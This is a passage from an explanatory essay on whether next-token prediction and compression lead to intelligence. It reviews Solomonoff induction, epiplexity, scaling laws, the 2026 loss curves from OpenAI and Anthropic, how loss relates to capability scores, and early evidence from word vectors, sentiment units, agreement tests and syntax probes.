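If a program of $N$ bits is producing the data, the vote will be wrong at most $N$ times, however long the data runs. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because that weight was on programs that have now failed. The true program always keeps its weight of $2^{-N}$, so the total can halve at most $N$ times. A similar result covers sources that are partly random. Over an endless sequence, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where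 $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source $\mu$ (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Universal Predictors*). In terms of compression, Solomonoff induction needs at most $\ell(q)$ more bits in total than a computable predictor $q$ whose program is $\ell(q)$ bits long.

No computer can carry this out, because it would have to know what every program outputs. No general method can tell a program that will never print another symbol from one that is merely slow. Approximations can be computed, but they lose the guarantee. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis in which Tom Sterkenburg concluded that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. An approximation can fail because, for any computable predictor, someone can write a short program that runs that predictor and always prints the symbol to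 which the predictor gives the lowest probability.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the ideal in a 2023 talk to explain why learning from unlabelled data works. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarises the argument. Suppose that $X$ is a large pile of text and $Y$ is the data for some task. If they share structure, a perfect compressor has to describe that structure only once:

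$$K(X,Y)<K(X)+K(Y)$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A compressor that didn't use everything $X$ and $Y$ have in common would produce a longer result than necessary, so a good enough joint compressor must use whatever in $X$ helps compress $Y$. Sutskever argued that large neural networks trained by gradient descent approximate this ideal compressor.

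The inequality is sound, but its usefulness depends on how good the approximation is. Gzip would save almost nothing by compressing a novel together with its French translation, since it looks only for repeated strings. According to the forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at the talk raised the further problem that the order of the data affects a network in training but not Kolmogorov complexity.

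Grau-Moya and colleagues tested how close ordinary networks can come to a universal predictor. They generated random programs in a tiny but fully general programming language and trained networks to predict the programs' output. Larger networks did better. On simpler data with a computable optimal predictor, the largest transformers and LSTMs matched that predictor. Transformers trained on program output also improved slightly on 15 other algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. But transformers did badly on sequences four times longer than those in training, which a universal predictor would handle easily. Next-symbol training can therefore produce general prediction strategies, though within narrow limits. Human text may be better training data than random programs, because people wrote it about things that matter to them.

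### From compression to intelligence

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known direct evidence on this step. The researchers compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, using average scores as a working measure of intelligence. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text it was unlikely to have trained on. The correlation between bits and scores was -0.93 overall and about -0.95 within each area, where -1 would be a perfect straight line. This held across different tokenisers and network designs.

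The correlation between compression and benchmark scores was much weaker when the text didn't match the benchmark, for example when the text was ordinary web pages and the benchmark was mathematics. The study tested only base models, and it left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they had apparently trained on benchmark questions. So compression of suitable text predicted the abilities of base models well in 2024. But bigger models with more training data tend to do better at both compression and benchmarks, and a correlation can't show that compressing well produces the ability.

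Most of the bits in text encode trivia, which is a good reason to doubt the argument. Take a medical report of 3,000 characters that ends with one of eight equally likely diagnoses. At 0.8 bits per character, the report takes about 2,400 bits, and a model that could work out the diagnosis from the symptoms would save 3 of them, or about 0.1%. The rest encode names, dates and choices of wording. Defenders can reply that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and stock phrases, savings like these are among the few that remain. That seems right, but memorising more names and dates also lowers the loss, and we can't tell from the total loss which kind of saving a model has made.

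Gzip is a simpler counterexample. It replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes, which shrinks Wikipedia by two thirds without any understanding of the text. If compression does require intelligence, it must be only for compression beyond what gzip achieves. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SuperARC* that methods like gzip capture statistical regularities but not the rules that generate data. They asked language models for formulas that reproduce number sequences, and on harder sequences the models tended to give back the sequence itself. They conclude that further progress requires combining language models with symbolic methods. However, the models they tested include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

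A more theoretical objection is that entropy and Kolmogorov complexity take no account of limits on computation. By either measure, running a fixed program can't add any significant information. Yet AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm, and ended up with megabytes of weights that play better than any human. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) respond by putting a time limit on the two-part code. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time $T$, they choose the one that minimises

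$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The length of the chosen program, $|P|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with that much computation can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to that learner.

The training curve gives a rough estimate of both. The area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss estimates the epiplexity, and the area below the line is the part that stayed unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under one rule, the loss fell almost at once because the pattern was trivial. Under another, it never fell because the output looked random. A third rule, just as short, produced moving patterns that a network kept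 learning about for a long time, so the data had high epiplexity.

Their chess experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that better compression means more learning. They trained transformers on the same games in two formats, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and raised the final loss, but it also raised epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on this format were much better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. Lower loss still means better prediction when the data and format are the same, but across different data it can mean that there was less to learn.

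The measurements also support the point about trivia. With a budget of $6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, structure made up a tiny fraction of the information in every dataset. Web text had the most, ahead of chess games, and over 99% of the information in a set of small images was random. However, estimates from the training curve are typically several times larger than those from a more rigorous procedure, and high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

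A separate test suggests that epiplexity is a useful but coarse measure. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) compares 26 programs that generate synthetic data for pretraining. Data with more epiplexity tended to give lower perplexity on real text later (rank correlation -0.64), while the final loss on the synthetic data was almost uncorrelated with that perplexity (-0.08). But in two of three automated searches for better programs, the final program gave better results than an earlier one with more epiplexity.

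## Whether more compute keeps lowering the loss, and what lower loss brings

When researchers keep the kind of text, its format and the network design fixed, and increase only the size of the network and the amount of training text, the loss falls so regularly that a short formula can describe it. Such formulas, called scaling laws, are the main evidence that next-token prediction keeps improving with compute. It is harder to determine how much ability a lower loss brings.

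### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power of model size, of data and of compute, as long as neither of the other two was holding the model back. For model size $N$ the fit was

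$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

so each doubling of the model cut the loss by about 5%. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference. The fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years were accordingly big and short of text. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens.

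Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with three terms:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these added losses, while $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as the model and the training text grow.

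Training compute is roughly $C=6ND$. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model predicts, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. With $C$ fixed, a larger model has to read less. The loss is lowest where shifting compute in either direction stops helping, which is where

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}}=\frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, model size and data should both grow in proportion to the square root of compute. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60%. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed in 2024 that much of the disagreement with the 2020 study arose because that study's parameter counts excluded the parameters that turn tokens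 into lists of numbers. These make up a large share of a small model.

The 2022 fit was also wrong, because its published constants implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on several times more text per parameter than the 20 tokens used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. They also found that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their corrected constants are $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $a=0.3478$ and $b=0.3658$, which give an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

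For Chinchilla, $N^{a}$ is $(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}$, or about 5,915, so the size penalty is 482 divided by 5,915, which is 0.082. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table (figures are rounded):

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
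| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Gopher's extra size lowers its loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by nearly 0.06. The model in the last row uses a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, which lowers the perplexity from 7.2 to 6.6. Most of the loss is the constant $E$, which more compute can't reduce, and the extra compute removes more than half of the removable part. Each halving of that part takes roughly fifty times as much compute.

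So the method passes Sutton's third test in the sense that the formula has no plateau short of $E$, but each equal improvement takes many times more compute than the last. The formula also depends on a growing supply of fresh text, which may not last. $E$ is a poor guide to how predictable human writing is, because it is fitted to one collection of text and one tokeniser, and the correction alone moved it from 1.69 to 1.82.

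### The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Frontier developers usually keep their models' losses secret, but two of them published figures in late 2026, during a debate about whether companies should agree to pace AI development and use loss as a yardstick. The first figures appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). It describes the core of modern AI as "training a compressor" on a very large body of data, and gives the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of OpenAI's base models on held-out code from the company's own codebase.

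Loss on code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. These values are low because code is more predictable than prose. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity abilities advanced as the loss fell.

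Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The second line covers only about nine months, so the ratio is uncertain, and METR's range for it is about four to ten.

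One explanation for the sharp bend is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and then used compute that it couldn't use before. That would produce the bend without a lasting change in the pace of research. The timing fits, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

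The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on text in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend, but he notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve look too flat. It would not explain a steep fall in 2026, long after the change.

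Anthropic's figures are a partial check, since a flaw in OpenAI's test set would not affect them. Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in December. The numbers here come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, reaching 0.225 with an internal model from November. The best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237.

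These figures support a milder decline in Anthropic's curve in 2026 than the plunge the report describes. From them, a sevenfold acceleration appears to be specific to OpenAI, as we would expect from gw's account. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the changes in each company's loss are comparable.

### How much of the fall came from compute

These curves plot loss against the date, so none of them is a scaling law. A falling loss could come from bigger runs, better text, better network designs or all of these. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart as evidence that pre-training is still improving but would like to see training compute on the horizontal axis.

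McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and often far less, including models that advanced the frontier. By the rule $C=6ND$, Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations in 2024, so even a run of $10^{26}$ operations would have used less than three times as much. Under a fixed recipe, tripling the compute removes less than a fifth of the removable loss. Much of the remaining improvement must have come from better algorithms and better data. Kaplan also concludes that algorithmic progress has come to dominate the growth in what models can do.

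Patel and Han measured savings from better data and better model recipes at a much smaller scale, and their results support the same conclusion. These improvements change the constants in the formula, so the same $N$ and $D$ give a lower loss.

This weakens the crudest reading of the bitter lesson, in which a developer keeps the same methods and buys more chips. It is less of a problem for Sutton's own version. The $10^{26}$ figure covers a single training run, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some algorithmic gains, like the one from switching to transformers, also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a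 design that runs only part of the network for each token, might reduce the compute needed by 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but by a factor of four at $10^{25}$. The contributions of compute and algorithms can't be cleanly separated when an algorithm's value depends on the amount of compute.

### What lower loss buys

To compare loss with ability, researchers usually measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, and Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's scores. The last column of the table below comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

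| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting code, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores about 14 points higher than GPT-4o, roughly twice the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (though the early scores are imprecise). GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores about ten points lower. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

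In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything the model learns during that stage.

The table also contains evidence for the other side. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores about ten points higher. OpenAI also found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning first. Tests without long reasoning measure pretraining more directly, because long reasoning can make up for a weaker base model.

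The best attempt to separate the two contributions uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how well the base models of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 predicted text written after their training data ended. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At fixed perplexity, the score rises by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

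So about half of the recent progress in these models would have happened with no improvement in prediction. The release date stands in for better post-training, longer reasoning and anything else that improved over those 18 months, so the 52% doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. The study weakens Ord's objection about code, because the result barely changed when Ivanov used web text or miscellaneous documents instead.

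Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that came at about the time reasoning models arrived. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research. The index scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but both dates fit poorly with loss as the main driver, since OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024 and 2025.

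METR found that OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but its score on the index did not speed up nearly as much. A given drop in loss does not seem to bring a fixed gain in ability, even within one company.

Developers can also raise the loss without harming the model. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. Kaplan lists more realistic ways, such as changing how training winds down or training on another objective alongside next-token prediction. Lower loss is therefore good evidence of a better base model when developers are trying to lower it, but much weaker evidence once they have a reason not to.

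### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, while scores on particular tasks can sit near zero and then shoot up. Part of the reason is the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that it counts only if every token is right, and that the model gets each token right independently with the same probability:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
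|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, but someone who saw only the right column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits in each answer would need to change to make it correct, and most of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

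Multiple choice needs a different explanation, because the answer can be a single token. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues gave one in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the wrong answers. If a larger model raises the correct answer from 10% to 20% and one wrong answer from 8% to 25%, the loss on that question falls even though the model has gone from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which change much less regularly with scale.

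The jumps are still real for someone who uses the model, because a program that is 95% correct may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid. The smoother measures show that the underlying improvement began before the jumps, which is a reason to expect that forecasting is possible.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reported some success in predicting benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. The usual method predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a simple power of training compute on several common benchmarks, and this relationship extrapolated better than the two-stage method. The largest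 models had 17 billion parameters, and the largest training sets had 350 billion tokens.

That result covers benchmarks on which small models already score well enough to fit a curve. It doesn't help much in predicting abilities that no smaller model has shown. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the loss axis. A developer can forecast the next model's loss fairly well before training it, and often its scores on familiar tests, but has to run the model to find out what else it can do.

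## Early evidence that text prediction learns meaning, 2013 to 2019

A model's loss doesn't show what it has learned, so researchers also test its behaviour or examine its internal activations. They began doing this years before the first scaling laws, with far smaller networks.

In the 1950s the linguist J. R. Firth popularised the idea behind this work, that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. Someone who reads "she poured the brellin into two cups and waited for it to cool" can guess that "brellin", an invented word, means a hot drink, because "tea" and "coffee" appear in the same contexts. A network that learns which words go together should therefore learn something about what they mean.

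### Words as vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method now known as word2vec, which gives each word a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred). One version averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it to predict the missing word. The other, skip-gram, uses a single word to predict its neighbours up to ten places away. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "kitten", end up with similar vectors, whereas a plain vocabulary table treats them as unrelated entries.

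The differences between vectors also turned out to carry meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a program can answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by arithmetic. With made-up vectors of two numbers each, where king is (5, 1), man is (1, 1) and woman is (1, 2):

$$\text{king}-\text{man}+\text{woman}=(5,1)-(1,1)+(1,2)=(5,2)$$

The program then looks for the word whose vector is closest in direction to (5, 2). It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

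| Word | Vector | Cosine with (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | 0.98 |
| queen | (4, 3) | 0.97 |
| man | (1, 1) | 0.92 |
| woman | (1, 2) | 0.75 |

The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to the vector for "king". The program returns "queen" only because it excludes every word in the question. Mikolov and colleagues mention this rule in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without the rule, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" here) in 93% of cases and the added word ("woman") in another 5%.

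For some relations, the vector arithmetic was hardly necessary. For plurals, choosing the starting word's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the difference between the example words instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. But across all the categories, the full method scored 60% on one set of vectors, 36 points more than choosing the nearest neighbour. The differences therefore do carry information, though less than the famous example suggests. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, found that they match human judgement better for some relations than for others.

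Using their best word vectors, Mikolov and colleagues correctly answered 65.6% of nearly 20,000 analogy questions, counting only exact matches. Given Japan and sushi as an example, one set of vectors correctly matched Germany with bratwurst but wrongly matched France with tapas, which are Spanish.

This was better evidence for Firth's idea than for next-token prediction. Word2vec uses the words on both sides of its target and largely ignores their order. Mikolov and colleagues could answer only 9% of the questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family relations) using vectors from a recurrent network trained to predict the next word of the same text, compared with 55% using skip-gram vectors. Word2vec also gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river, while a network that processes whole sentences can distinguish the two meanings.

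### Reusing a network that predicts

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained LSTMs to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM trained only on labelled reviews had an error rate of 13.5%, and its training was unstable. Pretraining it to predict the next word in unlabelled reviews lowered the error to 7.64% (the figure in the paper's table, though its text gives 8.98%). Starting from word2vec vectors instead gave an error of 10%, which suggests that the pretrained network had learned more than the meanings of individual words.

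Pretraining a network to read a review and reproduce it worked better than next-word prediction, with an error of 7.24%. On a set of single-sentence reviews, next-word pretraining raised the error slightly, from 20.3% to 21.7%. Dai and Le suspected that predicting the next word teaches a network to look only a few words ahead. Pretraining also made the networks much easier to train, which could explain part of the gain without any better understanding of the text.

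Stronger evidence came from training on much more text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network for a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used labelled film reviews to fit a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units, and found that it relied mostly on one unit, whose value was high in positive passages and low in negative ones. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units and 94.1% for the best system of the time.

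Pretraining used no sentiment labels. The network presumably learned to track sentiment because a reviewer's opinion affects which words come next. Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote new reviews. With the positive value it produced "Best hammock ever!", and with the negative value "The package received was blank and has no barcode." The negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, but the unit clearly influenced the output, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

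The finding was also narrow. Sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the text of product reviews, and the network did much worse on other material. On a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79, while an earlier system reached 0.87. On a large set of Yelp reviews, it did slightly worse than a simple classifier that counts word sequences.

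### Grammar without grammar lessons

Verb agreement in English is a good test of grammar because the verb has to match its subject, not the nearest noun. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", linguists call the distracting singular noun "cabinet" an attractor. A model passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested whether LSTMs can learn subject-verb agreement. An LSTM trained directly to choose between singular and plural verbs made errors in 0.83% of cases, and in only 17.6% when four attractors (nouns that differ in number from the subject) came between subject and verb. An LSTM of similar size trained to predict the next word made errors in 6.78% of all cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with about a billion parameters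 made errors in 28.5% of cases with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn this kind of grammar and that networks need more direct training.

Less than two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word of Wikipedia in four languages. Because meaning can help a model choose correctly (dogs bark, but neighbourhoods don't), they also tested nonsense sentences, such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the LSTMs and, for comparison, a model that counts five-word sequences.

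| Model and sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM, ordinary | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 88.4% on nonsense sentences and 94.5% on ordinary ones, only slightly better than the network. On the English sentences from the 2016 study, the new LSTM easily beat Google's much larger model and came close to matching the network trained directly on agreement. Gulordava and colleagues credited careful tuning but did not establish which change mattered.

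They also compared 68 versions of the LSTM in each language. Versions with lower perplexity tended to get agreement right more often, with correlations between perplexity and accuracy ranging from -0.55 in Hebrew to -0.78 in English. This is early evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at grammar, though the English test had only 41 original sentences. LSTMs still did poorly on rarer constructions such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", according to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review of this research.

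### ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT

In 2018 three models made pretraining the normal way to build language systems. All three learned from unlabelled text, but they predicted different things.

| Model | What it predicts | Context for each prediction | How developers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | The next token and, separately, the previous one | One side at a time | Fed its activations into another network |
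| GPT-1 | The next token | Earlier tokens only | Fine-tuned the whole network |
| BERT | Hidden tokens | Both sides together | Fine-tuned the whole network |

ELMo, described in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), combined two LSTM language models that process text in opposite directions. It built each word's vector from the models' activations, which depend on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" could now have different vectors in different sentences. Adding these vectors to existing systems improved results on six kinds of task. On SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

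OpenAI's GPT-1 was a transformer with 117 million parameters, trained to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. After fine-tuning on each of 12 tasks, it set new records on 9 of them, mostly beating systems designed for the specific task.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) outperformed GPT-1 within months of its release. BERT learns by predicting a hidden 15% of the tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 86.7% accuracy, 4.6 points above the previous best.

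In 2018 the evidence favoured filling in blanks over predicting the next token, at least for classifying text and answering questions about it. But BERT's training doesn't give it a natural way to generate text, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that models pretrained to generate text do better than BERT on tasks that require generation. In 2019 OpenAI stayed with next-token prediction for GPT-2, which attempted tasks without fine-tuning.

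### Right answers for the wrong reasons

High benchmark scores don't prove understanding if a model can get them some other way. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested whether this was happening on the same kind of task as MultiNLI. In the standard data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. They wrote examples where this rule fails, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test. On each of three types of example where the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored below 20%, compared with 50% for guessing.

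Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found a similar problem that year in a test where the model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions connects them. BERT's best score was 77%, three points below the score of people with no training in the task. But the correct assumption contained words such as "not" more often than the wrong one. Niven and Kao added a mirror image of each argument, with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions swapped, so that such words no longer helped. BERT's best score fell to 53%, about the same as guessing.

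These results greatly weakened benchmark scores as evidence of understanding. They are weaker evidence against pretraining, because the models learned the shortcuts from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. When McCoy and colleagues added fine-tuning examples that broke the word-overlap rule, BERT learned to handle them well, so a pretrained model may have learned more about sentences than a flawed test requires.

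### Finding syntax trees with a probe

Looking inside the network avoids some of these problems. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations without changing the model. If the probe can predict, for example, whether each word is a noun or a verb, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, searched for whole syntax trees, the diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. An example in their companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, is "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away, although "store" stands right next to "was" in the sentence. The probe learns one matrix $B$, the same for all sentences, that makes distances between activations match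 distances in the tree:

$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\approx d(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations for two words, and $d$ is the number of links between them. To recover a tree, the researchers connected all the words of a new sentence using the links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of these links matched the ones linguists had drawn.

| Source of the tree | Links correct |
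|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo | 77.0% |
| BERT (large version) | 82.5% |

The probe needed only 64 to 128 of about 1,000 dimensions, so syntax took up a small part of the models' representation space. Neither ELMo nor BERT was trained on syntax trees. Researchers still use the method, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies it to large language models.

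### What the probe learns for itself

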